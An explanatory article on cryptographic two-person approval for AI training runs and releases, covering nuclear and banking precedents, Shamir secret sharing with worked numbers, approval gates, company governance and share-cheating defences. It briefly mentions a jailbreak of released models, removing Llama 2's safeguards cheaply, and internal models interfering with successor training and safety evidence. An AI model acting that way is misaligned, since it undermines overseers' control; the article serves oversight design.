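# Cryptographic Two-Person Approval for High-Risk AI Training and Deployment

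## The two-person rule and how secret sharing works

Cryptographic two-person approval is a control, so far only proposed, on the riskiest steps in building artificial intelligence. Nobody could start a dangerous training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or deploy the finished model (put it into use) unless at least one other authorised person agreed. Each approver would agree by contributing a secret number that the others can check. The proposal combines two ideas with long records of use. Two-person rules come from banking and nuclear weapons, and secret sharing, a way of splitting a key among several holders, dates from 1979.

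### What a two-person rule prevents

A two-person rule, also called dual control, requires at least two authorised people to agree before an action can be taken. One person's mistake or malice, or a threat against one person, should then not be enough to cause harm. For nuclear explosives, the aim stated in the US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is to ensure that "no lone individual has unrestricted access". The rule in *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter, requires both people to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action.

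*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the two-person rule back at least to 1855, when a British railway company shipped gold in safes with two locks and separated the keys during the rail journey. Thieves with inside help took wax impressions of both keys and stole the gold. By 1904, a committee of American bankers was recommending that two people attend every opening and closing of a vault.

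The best-known device for enforcing the two-person rule is the permissive action link, which is built into or attached to a nuclear weapon system and blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, set out the aims in a paper attached to a presidential memorandum of June 1962. The links were to guard against "an individual psychotic", meet the legal and political requirements of US control, stop unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and make a seized weapon useless to whoever had seized it. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) includes American troops who are "rogue (or pressured)" in its list of threats, and identifies the allies as the original worry. To reset the lock on early links, one man entered half the code and a second man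 entered the other half.

Pedersen distinguishes engineered safeguards like these from human ones, which work only as long as people follow the procedure. Human procedures also tend to allow exceptions, which a lock rules out whether or not they are justified. President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* summarises the US Air Force's 2013 instruction, which allowed crews to break the rule when an emergency immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon.

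A two-person rule makes coercion only slightly harder, because a criminal can threaten both people. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow knew from an employee which two guards could open the vault between them. They doused both guards in flammable liquid until the guards gave in, and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, kidnappers seized the family of one bank official and the wife of his supervisor. Both men held vault keys, and the gang took £26.5 million.

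The two-person rule also doesn't ensure that a decision is wise. The Department of Defense states that the President has sole authority to use US nuclear weapons, so the rule applies only to the people who handle the weapons. Two approvers of an AI training run could likewise agree, honestly and without pressure, to a run they should have refused.

### The rule in software

Software companies mostly apply the rule to access. No engineer has standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague for approval, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. *Frontier Model Security*, a 2023 post by the AI company Anthropic, proposed this arrangement for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their day. Anthropic called the arrangement multi-party authorisation and described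 it as already widespread in large technology companies and feasible for small AI labs. It also suggested that governments could make it a condition of their contracts.

Anthropic has since publicly described a narrower adoption. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. The control therefore protects against theft but does not settle who may start a training run or release a model. In the accompanying report, Anthropic also placed "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, defining them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or who can request time-limited access. Those are the employees who would make the requests in a two-party scheme. Anthropic has revised its rules several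 times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, so the 2025 documents are evidence of what it did then, not of its current rules.

A request-and-approve system also lets the second person approve requests without checking them. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a stricter system called ISE-T, for "I See Everything Twice". In Pedersen's account, two administrators must each make the same change on cloned copies of a system before it takes effect. The researchers asked test users to plant a back door, without specifying what kind. No two users chose the same back door in the same place, so none of the changes matched and ISE-T detected them all. The drawback is that all work must be done twice.

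### Basic cryptographic terms

Suppose two people must approve a training run. Their approval applies to an approval package consisting of the exact run configuration, the compute budget, the test results so far and an expiry date.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the formula is sound, there is no practical way to find two different files with the same hash. An approver who keeps the hash of the package can detect any later edit, even a change to one digit of the compute budget.

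A commitment is a published value that fixes a number in advance, so that others can check a later claim about it. A simple way to make one is to hash the number together with a long random string, publish the hash, and reveal the number and the string later. Without the random string, anyone could discover a committed whole number from 0 to 10 by hashing all eleven candidates and seeing which one matched.

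A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It proves that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not that the signer read the message or was the key's rightful owner.

Secret sharing splits a secret, usually a key, into pieces called shares. The dealer creates the shares and hands them out. The threshold is the number of shares needed to recover the secret. Cryptographers write this as k-of-n, so 2-of-3 means any two of the three holders can recover the secret together. In an approval system, the secret might be the key that decrypts a model's weights or the key that signs the instruction to start a run, and a person would approve by contributing a share.

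### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

If a key is split by cutting it in half, as the weapon crews did with their codes, anyone who holds one half can guess the full key much more easily. Someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000.

Physical locks avoid the leak but quickly become impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Every group of five must be blocked by at least one lock that none of them can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs 252 keys, one for every lock that blocks five of the other ten.

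Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through any single point. So the dealer can hide the secret where a line crosses the vertical axis and give each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can then draw the line and read off the secret. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, and for a threshold of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1.

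The arithmetic runs modulo a prime number, so values wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 11, for example, the only numbers are 0 to 10, and 13 becomes 2. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of shares.

Say the secret is 7, and the dealer wants a 2-of-3 scheme. The dealer draws a random slope between 0 and 10, gets 3, and so has the line f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11. The three shares are:

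- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

Any two holders can recover the same secret by working out the slope of the line and following it back to x = 0.

| Shares pooled | Slope (modulo 11) | Secret, f(0) (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 2 × 3 = −4 = 7 |
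| f(1) = 10 and f(3) = 5 | (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

From her own share, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. If the secret is 0, the slope is 10; if the secret is 1, the slope is 9; and so on, up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits her share with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope, so her share makes no secret more or less likely than before. The same is true for the other two holders, because modulo a prime exactly one slope fits each possible secret. The proof requires the dealer to allow a slope of 0. A dealer might want to exclude 0 because every share would then equal the secret, but excluding it would let the first holder rule out 10 as the secret.

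A faster computer does not help someone with only one share, because one share reveals nothing about the secret. Tompa and Woll (1988), in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters*, point out that this is unusual. Most cryptography, including digital signatures, relies on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. Real systems need a prime far larger than 11, because with only eleven possible values, a random guess has a one-in-eleven chance of being right.

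The threshold also protects against accidents. In the 2-of-3 example, if one holder loses a share and a thief copies one of the other two, the holders can still recover the secret and the thief can't. The dealer can replace the shares without changing the secret by choosing a new random slope. With 7 + 5x, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. Old shares no longer work with new ones, so combining the first holder's old 10 with the second holder's new 6 gives 3 instead of 7.

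Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and the signing machine uses any three cards to rebuild the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge a signature. Two features matter for approvals. First, the machine briefly holds the complete key, so the executives depend on it to erase that copy. Second, the shares are not tied to a particular cheque, so with any three cards the machine will sign any cheque, whatever the payee or amount. Shamir also suggested giving the company's president three shares, which would let the president sign alone and so defeat a two-person rule.

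ICANN, which coordinates internet names, uses Shamir's scheme today to protect a recovery key for the security system behind those names. According to Pedersen, trusted volunteers from around the world each hold a smartcard with one share, and at least five of them must take part in a recovery. Shamir's basic scheme doesn't check whether shares are valid, so a participant who submits a false one can lead the others to a wrong secret, as Tompa and Woll showed.

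### From approval tickets to cryptography

Several researchers have proposed that large training runs should begin only after every required party, in some versions governments, has approved them cryptographically. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveyed these proposals and reported that no prototype existed. Nobody had worked out how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one fails to respond, or how much delay the extra step would add.

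A standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 addresses part of this problem. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes weights that stay encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets conditions set by the model's builder. The standard doesn't check how many people agreed, and it applies to existing models, not to training.

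Without cryptographic approval, the sign-off for a training run is likely to be a ticket, which is a database entry with a name, a time and the word "approved". An administrator can edit the attached configuration after the approval, and someone with a stolen login can forge the approval itself. An approver can also later deny that she gave the approval or claim that she approved a different version, and the entry alone is not enough to settle the dispute.

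## Choosing what needs approval, who approves and how many

Before a company replaces its tickets with cryptographic approvals, it must decide which actions need approval, exactly what the approvers agree to, who they are and how many must agree. Even sound cryptography protects very little if the company chooses the wrong actions. For example, if only the start of training needs approval, one person can still publish the finished model.

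### Which steps need approval

A gate is a point in a model's lifecycle that requires approval to pass. There are five obvious places for one, and they differ in how much the company can undo if the approvers are wrong.

| Gate | What the company can undo afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Nearly everything. It can stop the run and delete the unfinished model, though it loses the money already spent. |
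| Continuing past a set amount of compute or level of capability | The same, as long as nobody has copied or used the unfinished model. |
| Internal use | It can switch the model off, but the code the model wrote and the models it helped to train remain. |
| Public release on the company's own servers | It can withdraw access, but not the answers that users already have. |
| Release of the weights | Nothing. Anyone may hold a copy. |

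Withdrawing a hosted model works in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government put export controls on them, Masnick reported on Techdirt. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the models were off the market for twenty days.

Weights cannot be withdrawn in this way once they are public, and the model's safeguards may not last either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip, despite Meta's investment in safety testing. Whoever approves a release of weights is therefore also approving any modified version that others can make from them.

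The approval gate for internal use is the easiest to overlook because no customer is involved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that models used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones, but staff may have been using the model for some time by then. The company does have an earlier check, since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review process before internal deployment.

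Someone has to choose the threshold that triggers approval in the middle of training. Compute is simple to measure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. Sastry and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million at the time. But better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Cheap further training, like the round done on Llama 2, would fall far below the threshold.

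Capability is closer to what people worry about, but harder to establish. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. In February 2026, discussing an earlier version of that threshold, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. If approval is required only when somebody judges that a model has crossed a threshold, that person controls whether approval is required.

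Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers capability thresholds for slowing the industry down, because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers caps on the compute that goes into AI research. A single company's approval gate can use both compute and capability thresholds. The run must stop when it reaches a set amount of compute, and capability tests at that point help the approvers decide whether it may continue. This way, the approvers can review the model before anyone has judged it dangerous.

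### What the approvers agree to

The approval package has to be specific enough that a machine or an auditor could tell when someone has departed from it. A hash of the sentence "we may train our next frontier model" fixes the wording but barely limits the run, because almost any run fits that description. The invented entries below show the difference between vague and specific terms.

| Too vague to enforce | Specific enough to check |
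|---|---|
| "Our next frontier model" | Hashes of the code, the configuration, the list of training data and any starting weights |
| "A large training run" | At most 2 × 10^26 operations, on one named cluster |
| "Passed safety testing" | Results of named tests, with the hash of the exact version tested |
| "With appropriate safeguards" | The hash of the filter settings and a list of who may use the model |
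| "When ready" | Valid from 10 January to 31 January, for one start only |

Without the third row, a company could test one version of a model, keep training it and release another, while each approver believed that the released version had passed. The last row stops someone from saving an approval for a year and using it when the reasons for it no longer apply.

An approval package can also specify too much. During long training runs, chips fail, and engineers restart from a saved version of the model and adjust settings. If the hash covers every setting, each adjustment cancels the approval, and staff will soon ask for a way around the system. A better package fixes a few items exactly, sets limits on others, such as total compute, and lists the changes that need fresh approval.

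Approvers can't judge whether a run is a good idea from its settings alone. They also need the reasoning behind it, and Anthropic's Risk Reports are a useful model for that. The reports cover which catastrophes the company considered, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. But a Risk Report can't replace an approval package, because Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering the relevant models as of a given date, rather than one for each run or release. An approver would need the relevant parts attached to the package, with their own hash.

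Using outside approvers makes it harder to keep the details of a run secret. Some details are confidential even within the company, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that anyone with a vote should receive carefully limited information. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might prove that a planned run stays under its compute limit without disclosing the model's design. But these proofs need an exact statement, so approvers still have to see the evidence to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A simpler solution, found in Anthropic's policy, is to give outside reviewers a nearly complete report and bind them to confidentiality.

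### Who decides at the companies

Anthropic's written policy already contains something close to a two-person rule. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to approve the development or deployment plans that follow from it. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors.

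The board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to dangers that other developers create anyway. Requiring these extra approvals is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything.

The arrangement specifies much less than a cryptographic rule would. The policy's sections on procedure and governance don't cover what happens if the two officers disagree, or describe any system that would block a run from starting unless both approve. The same two officers propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

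Outside reviewers comment but do not approve. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also ask for one, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. It says it hopes reviews will be finished before the board and Trust see the report but doesn't yet require this, so a critical review may arrive after the decision.

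The judgement of these few people matters more than it used to. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Without a fixed trigger for saying no, an approver has to make the case for stopping.

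Anthropic can still stop when it wants to, and in November 2026 it held back both releases and training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay to training, which Lifland puts at six weeks. Anthropic made both decisions on its own and can reverse them the same way.

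OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* separated advice from decisions more sharply. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* left approval to internal corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Neither framework gave anyone outside the company a vote. Both show how the companies divided the work in 2025, but they are weaker evidence of who signs in December 2026.

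OpenAI also voluntarily paused training of its most capable models in September and disclosed the pause at the end of November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. OpenAI's leaders published an essay at the same time as the disclosure, calling for shared limits on AI capability but, in Parekh's reading, naming no government role or means of enforcement.

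### Outsiders with access and governments with power

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have been able to see far more than published reports. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic can't block their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

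None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. They may well influence one, since a company that goes ahead despite a warning from people working in its offices will have to explain why if the warning becomes public. But they would become approvers only if the company or a law required their agreement before a run or release could go ahead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, doesn't go that far either. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Hiring an auditor doesn't give the auditor a say over what the company trains. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end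 of January 2027 and could be a natural place for a two-person rule.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (Wheatley, 2026) reported an early version of this proposal on 10 June 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes it in an outline for legislation. Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could then block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

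Parekh calls the combined plan close to a licence to train, but a power to block differs from a requirement to approve. If an agency can only block, a run goes ahead when the agency is slow, short of staff or unaware of it. If the agency holds a necessary share of a key, the run cannot go ahead until the agency approves it. This choice determines who bears the consequences of delay, and it probably matters more than whether the approval uses cryptography.

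Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that a good procedure can remove the contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He thinks the power would bring many huge problems but would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

### Sharing the start switch

The closest published forerunner of cryptographic approval for training runs is a short passage in Sastry and colleagues' 2024 paper on computing power. They propose that several parties share control of a "start switch", or that one third party control it. Digital votes and vetoes would determine how large amounts of compute may be used to train or run models. AI chips would process a job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. Within one country, the parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international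 body, and they would need incentives to assess the risk accurately.

The scheme uses multisignatures, where each party signs with its own private key and the machine counts the signatures. In secret sharing, the parties' shares instead combine into a single key. Both methods can require a minimum number of approvers, and in both the machine has to refuse any job that lacks approval.

The idea predates the paper. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, listed "shareable execution control" as a research direction. ARCHES posed the problem of how a group of people could jointly control whether an AI system runs, so that no member could run it alone, but did not offer a design.

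Sastry and colleagues call their own version speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios, and the paper's many authors disagree about which of its mechanisms would be desirable at all. They cite permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. The comparison holds for the lock but is weaker for the judgement involved, because someone entering half of a launch code is checking that an order is genuine, whereas an approver of a training run has to decide whether the run is wise.

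Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue more insistently for vetoes in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which is about the military use of AI research. They argue that ethics reviews fail because the reviewers can't stop anything. In their account, responsibility is spread so thinly that everyone can disclaim it, restrained institutions lose out to less restrained ones, and paperwork takes the place of changing the decision. They propose a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, with triggers defined in advance, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. They would give seats to the communities most exposed to military AI and surveillance. The veto would not extend to inquiry or publication, so it would not cover the start of an ordinary training run.

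The diagnosis fits AI companies quite well, but the paper's mathematical model adds little support. It divides responsibility equally among the people in a chain of decisions and multiplies the result by the chance that they all coordinate. With its default of six people and a 95% chance for each of the other five, the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95^5 ÷ 6, or about 13%. For a system with a veto, the model sets the share at 100%, so the benefit of a veto is an assumption of the model.

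The paper's historical evidence also needs care, because the paper treats International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as comparable to a veto. An inspector's finding doesn't stop anything until governments act on it, and METR's staff at Anthropic are in much the same position.

### The power of a veto

Sastry and colleagues raise the main objection to sharing the switch in the same passage that proposes it. A veto makes it harder for one reckless party to act alone, but they warn that it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" that holds one. They note that giving many well-meaning stakeholders a veto has blocked desirable projects before, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

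Even without malice, an approver who can stop a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars can misuse that veto by asking for something in return. A government could ask for changes to what a model will say about politics. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. The export controls of June 2026 took two models off the market within about two weeks of their release, even though no shared switch was in place. A formal veto with published grounds might restrain a government more than it is restrained now, or it might just add to the government's powers.

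Part of the objection is about the threshold. In a k-of-n scheme, blocking a run takes n − k + 1 refusals. With 2-of-2, either approver can block it alone. 2-of-3 requires two refusals and 3-of-5 requires three, so no individual has a veto under either of these.

That protection also means a lone objector can't stop a bad run. Suppose the three approvers are two company officers and one outside auditor. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the officers can approve everything without the auditor. The company could instead require one approval from inside and one from outside, but outsiders would then have a veto again. Any threshold that lets outsiders stop a bad run also lets them obstruct a good one.

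Designers can limit a veto. The triggers and appeals that Sahoo and colleagues suggest would carry over to training runs. A refusal might have to name the faulty part of the package so that the company can correct it. It might also lapse after a set period unless the approver renews it. But an appeal gives the final say to whoever hears it. If the board can overrule an outside approver, the approver has a right to delay rather than a veto, though that right may still be worth having.

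Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers would also suit outside approvers: expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid, no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. A company's own officers can have the expertise, but any who own its shares have a financial interest in it.

### How many approvers

Simple probability shows the effect of each approval threshold. Suppose that each approver is reachable 95% of the time when a request arrives and would approve a bad run 10% of the time, and that every approver is asked and votes independently. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for AI approvals.

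Under 2-of-2, both approvers are reachable 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.3% of the time, and both approve a bad run 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Under 2-of-3, a bad run passes if exactly two approvers approve it (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases) or if all three do (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Enough approvers reachable | Bad run passes |
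|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 90.3% | 1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 85.7% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.86% |
| One of two insiders and one of two outsiders | 2, both from the same side | 99.5% | 3.6% |

Moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 nearly eliminates failures from absence but almost triples the number of bad runs that pass, because a run that one approver rejects can still pass if the other two approve it. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-2 on both measures, but it needs five qualified people who judge separately, and a company may struggle to find even two. Approvers who all rely on the same misleading test report will tend to make the same mistake. If they always agree, a bad run passes 10% of the time under every rule in the table.

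The third column matters less for AI than it would for a weapon, because few training runs have to begin on a particular afternoon. If each approver has an independent 95% chance of being reachable each day, a company that can wait three days will reach both members of a 2-of-2 pair more than 99.9% of the time. Illnesses and holidays last longer than a day, so the true figure is lower, but the company can still use a strict rule for decisions that can wait. The strictest rule should apply to releasing weights, which is rarely urgent and cannot be reversed. 3-of-3 looks reasonable for that decision despite its poor availability.

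The last column assumes that the company submits a bad run only once. If it submits the run ten times with trivial changes, and the approvers judge it afresh each time, the chance that it eventually passes a 2-of-2 rule rises from 1% to about 9.6%. Approvers should therefore see every earlier refusal of a similar package. Secret sharing alone doesn't record refusals, because a holder refuses by withholding a share, which leaves no trace.

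### Deadlock, deputies and emergencies

If the approvers disagree, the training run or release doesn't go ahead. That is usually the safe outcome, and a tie-breaking vote would only turn 2-of-2 approval into 2-of-3. An approver who never answers is harder to deal with than one who refuses, because they block the request without giving a reason. A deadline helps if missing it passes the request to a deputy. If missing it counted as consent, the company could get approval by submitting requests when approvers are too busy to respond.

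Deputies bring back some of the weakness the threshold was meant to remove. If each of two approvers has a deputy who may sign at any time, the arrangement is equivalent to the bottom row of the table, where a bad run passes 3.6% of the time. If a deputy may sign only when the principal is unreachable, two people still decide each case and the figure returns to 1%. The company can still wait for the stricter approver to go on holiday, so an auditor would want to see how often deputies sign and for which runs.

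A deputy should also have her own key share. If she uses a copy of her principal's, nobody can tell afterwards which of them approved, and a thief could steal the share from either of them. But ordinary shares all count equally, so with a 2-of-3 key, the deputy's share works even when the principal is available. The enforcement point (the machine or software that refuses to act without valid approval) therefore has to check separately that the principal is away.

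In an emergency, the useful action is nearly always to stop something, so stopping should need only one person. Any approver, and probably any senior engineer on duty, should be able to pause a run or withdraw a hosted model, while restarting it should require the full threshold of approvals. A false alarm would then leave some chips idle and lose some sales, but requiring two people to stop a model would let one absent or compromised approver keep a dangerous one running.

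Some emergencies require a release. After a jailbreak, a company may need to put new filters in front of a public model within hours, and under a strict package those filters count as a change to the approved deployment. The approvers can agree in advance to a narrow class of changes, such as filters that only block more requests, with an expiry date and immediate notice to every approver. It is hard to think of an emergency that would justify starting a frontier training run with only one person's approval.

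## Issuing shares whose correctness can be checked

Once a company has chosen its approvers and threshold, a dealer has to create the shares. Shamir's basic scheme relies on the dealer to hand out correct shares and on the holders to submit them unchanged. Approvers who distrust each other need a way to check both.

### How one holder can cheat another

In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret was 7, the line was 7 + 3x modulo 11, and the shares were 10, 2 and 5. Suppose holders 1 and 2 tell each other their shares to recover the secret. Tompa and Woll showed that holder 1 can learn the secret while leaving holder 2 with a wrong one. She doesn't need to know the secret or his share in advance, only his position, x = 2, which isn't secret because a dealer normally just numbers the holders.

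Holder 1 computes a second line, A(x), to add to the real one. She wants it to lower the secret by 1 and leave holder 2's share unchanged, so A(0) = −1 and A(2) = 0. The slope is therefore 1 ÷ 2, which is 6 modulo 11 because 2 × 6 = 12 ≡ 1. At her own position, A(1) = −1 + 6 = 5. She adds 5 to her true share of 10 to get 15, and announces it as 4 modulo 11.

Holder 2 combines the false 4 with his own 2. The slope is 2 − 4 = −2, so following the line back from 4 gives him 4 + 2 = 6. Holder 1 combines her real 10 with the 2 he announced and recovers 7.

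This method of cheating also works with higher thresholds, where one cheater can deceive all the other holders at once. Making the holders announce their shares simultaneously doesn't prevent it, because holder 1 can prepare her false share before hearing the other holder's.

A much larger prime doesn't help either. If the secret is a four-digit code and the prime has forty digits, a random forgery would almost certainly produce a number too long to be a code, and holder 2 would notice. But holder 1 lowers the code by exactly 1, so the result still looks like a code unless the real one was 0000.

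If the secret is the key that decrypts a model's weights, holder 2 will learn that he has the wrong key when it fails to decrypt them. By then holder 1 has used his share to recover the right key and no longer needs him. A machine that collected both shares privately would prevent this by hiding his share from her, but she could still make the recovery fail and blame him.

### Hiding the positions

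Tompa and Woll fix this by replacing the positions 1, 2 and 3 with secret ones. The dealer draws each holder's position at random from 1 to p − 1, where p is the prime, and tells it only to that holder. Holder 1 then can't design a line that equals zero at holder 2's position, because she doesn't know that position.

She can still guess. With a threshold of two, her false share and any particular false secret together define a false line. It crosses the real line at most once, and holder 2 accepts that false secret only if his position happens to be the crossing point. He could be at any of the p − 2 positions other than hers, so the chance is at most 1 in p − 2 for each false secret. With s possible secrets and a threshold of k, the chance that a cheat succeeds is at most:

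(s − 1)(k − 1) ÷ (p − k)

With 11 possible secrets and a threshold of two, a prime just over ten million keeps the chance of an undetected forgery below one in a million. For a 128-bit key, a prime of about 192 bits keeps it to around 1 in 2^64. The bound holds even if k − 1 holders conspire, already know the secret and have unlimited computing power. The chance can't be zero in any scheme where one share reveals nothing about the secret, because for every false secret, some forged share would combine with holder 2's share to produce it, and a cheater might guess that forged share.

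The repair detects cheating but doesn't identify the cheater, because the holders see only that the recovered number is outside the permitted range. If just two people took part and the dealer was honest, the honest holder can work out who lied but cannot prove it to anyone else. The cheater may also still get the secret, because the honest holder has already announced a true share.

Tompa and Woll partly solve that last problem. The dealer hides the real secret at a random place in a series of dummy values, and the holders recover the series one entry at a time, stopping at the first that isn't a dummy. To steal the secret, a cheater has to lie in the round that would reveal it. If she lies earlier, she almost certainly exposes the cheating and learns only a dummy. With 100 entries, her chance of success is about 1%, but the dealer has to share 100 values instead of one.

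### When the dealer is dishonest

The dealer can defend against lying holders more simply by signing each share, so that nobody can alter one unnoticed. But Feldman (1987) pointed out in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that a dishonest dealer can sign bad shares too.

Suppose the dealer gives holders 1 and 2 the correct shares, 10 and 2, but gives holder 3 a 9 instead of a 5. Holders 1 and 2 together recover 7, holders 1 and 3 recover 5, and holders 2 and 3 recover 10. All three shares have valid signatures. If holders 1 and 2 are company officers and holder 3 is an outside auditor, the officers can approve runs together, but the auditor's share doesn't work with either of theirs, and she wouldn't find out until she first tried to use it.

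With 2-of-2 sharing, the shares can't be inconsistent, because any two points lie on some line, but they can still lead to the wrong secret. The holders therefore need to check that their shares agree with each other and lead to the key in use.

### Feldman's commitments

In Feldman's solution, the dealer publishes the line in a disguised form. Anyone can test a share against it, but recovering the secret from it should be infeasible.

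The disguise uses powers of a number g. With g = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, the powers of 2 from 2^0 to 2^10 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12. The next power is 1 again, so exponents wrap around modulo 11, just as the shares do. The scheme then has three steps:

1. The dealer picks the line 7 + 3x and privately sends each holder a share, as before.
2. The dealer publishes two commitments, 2^7 = 13 for the secret and 2^3 = 8 for the slope.
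3. The holder at position x raises 2 to the power of the share and compares the result with 13 × 8^x.

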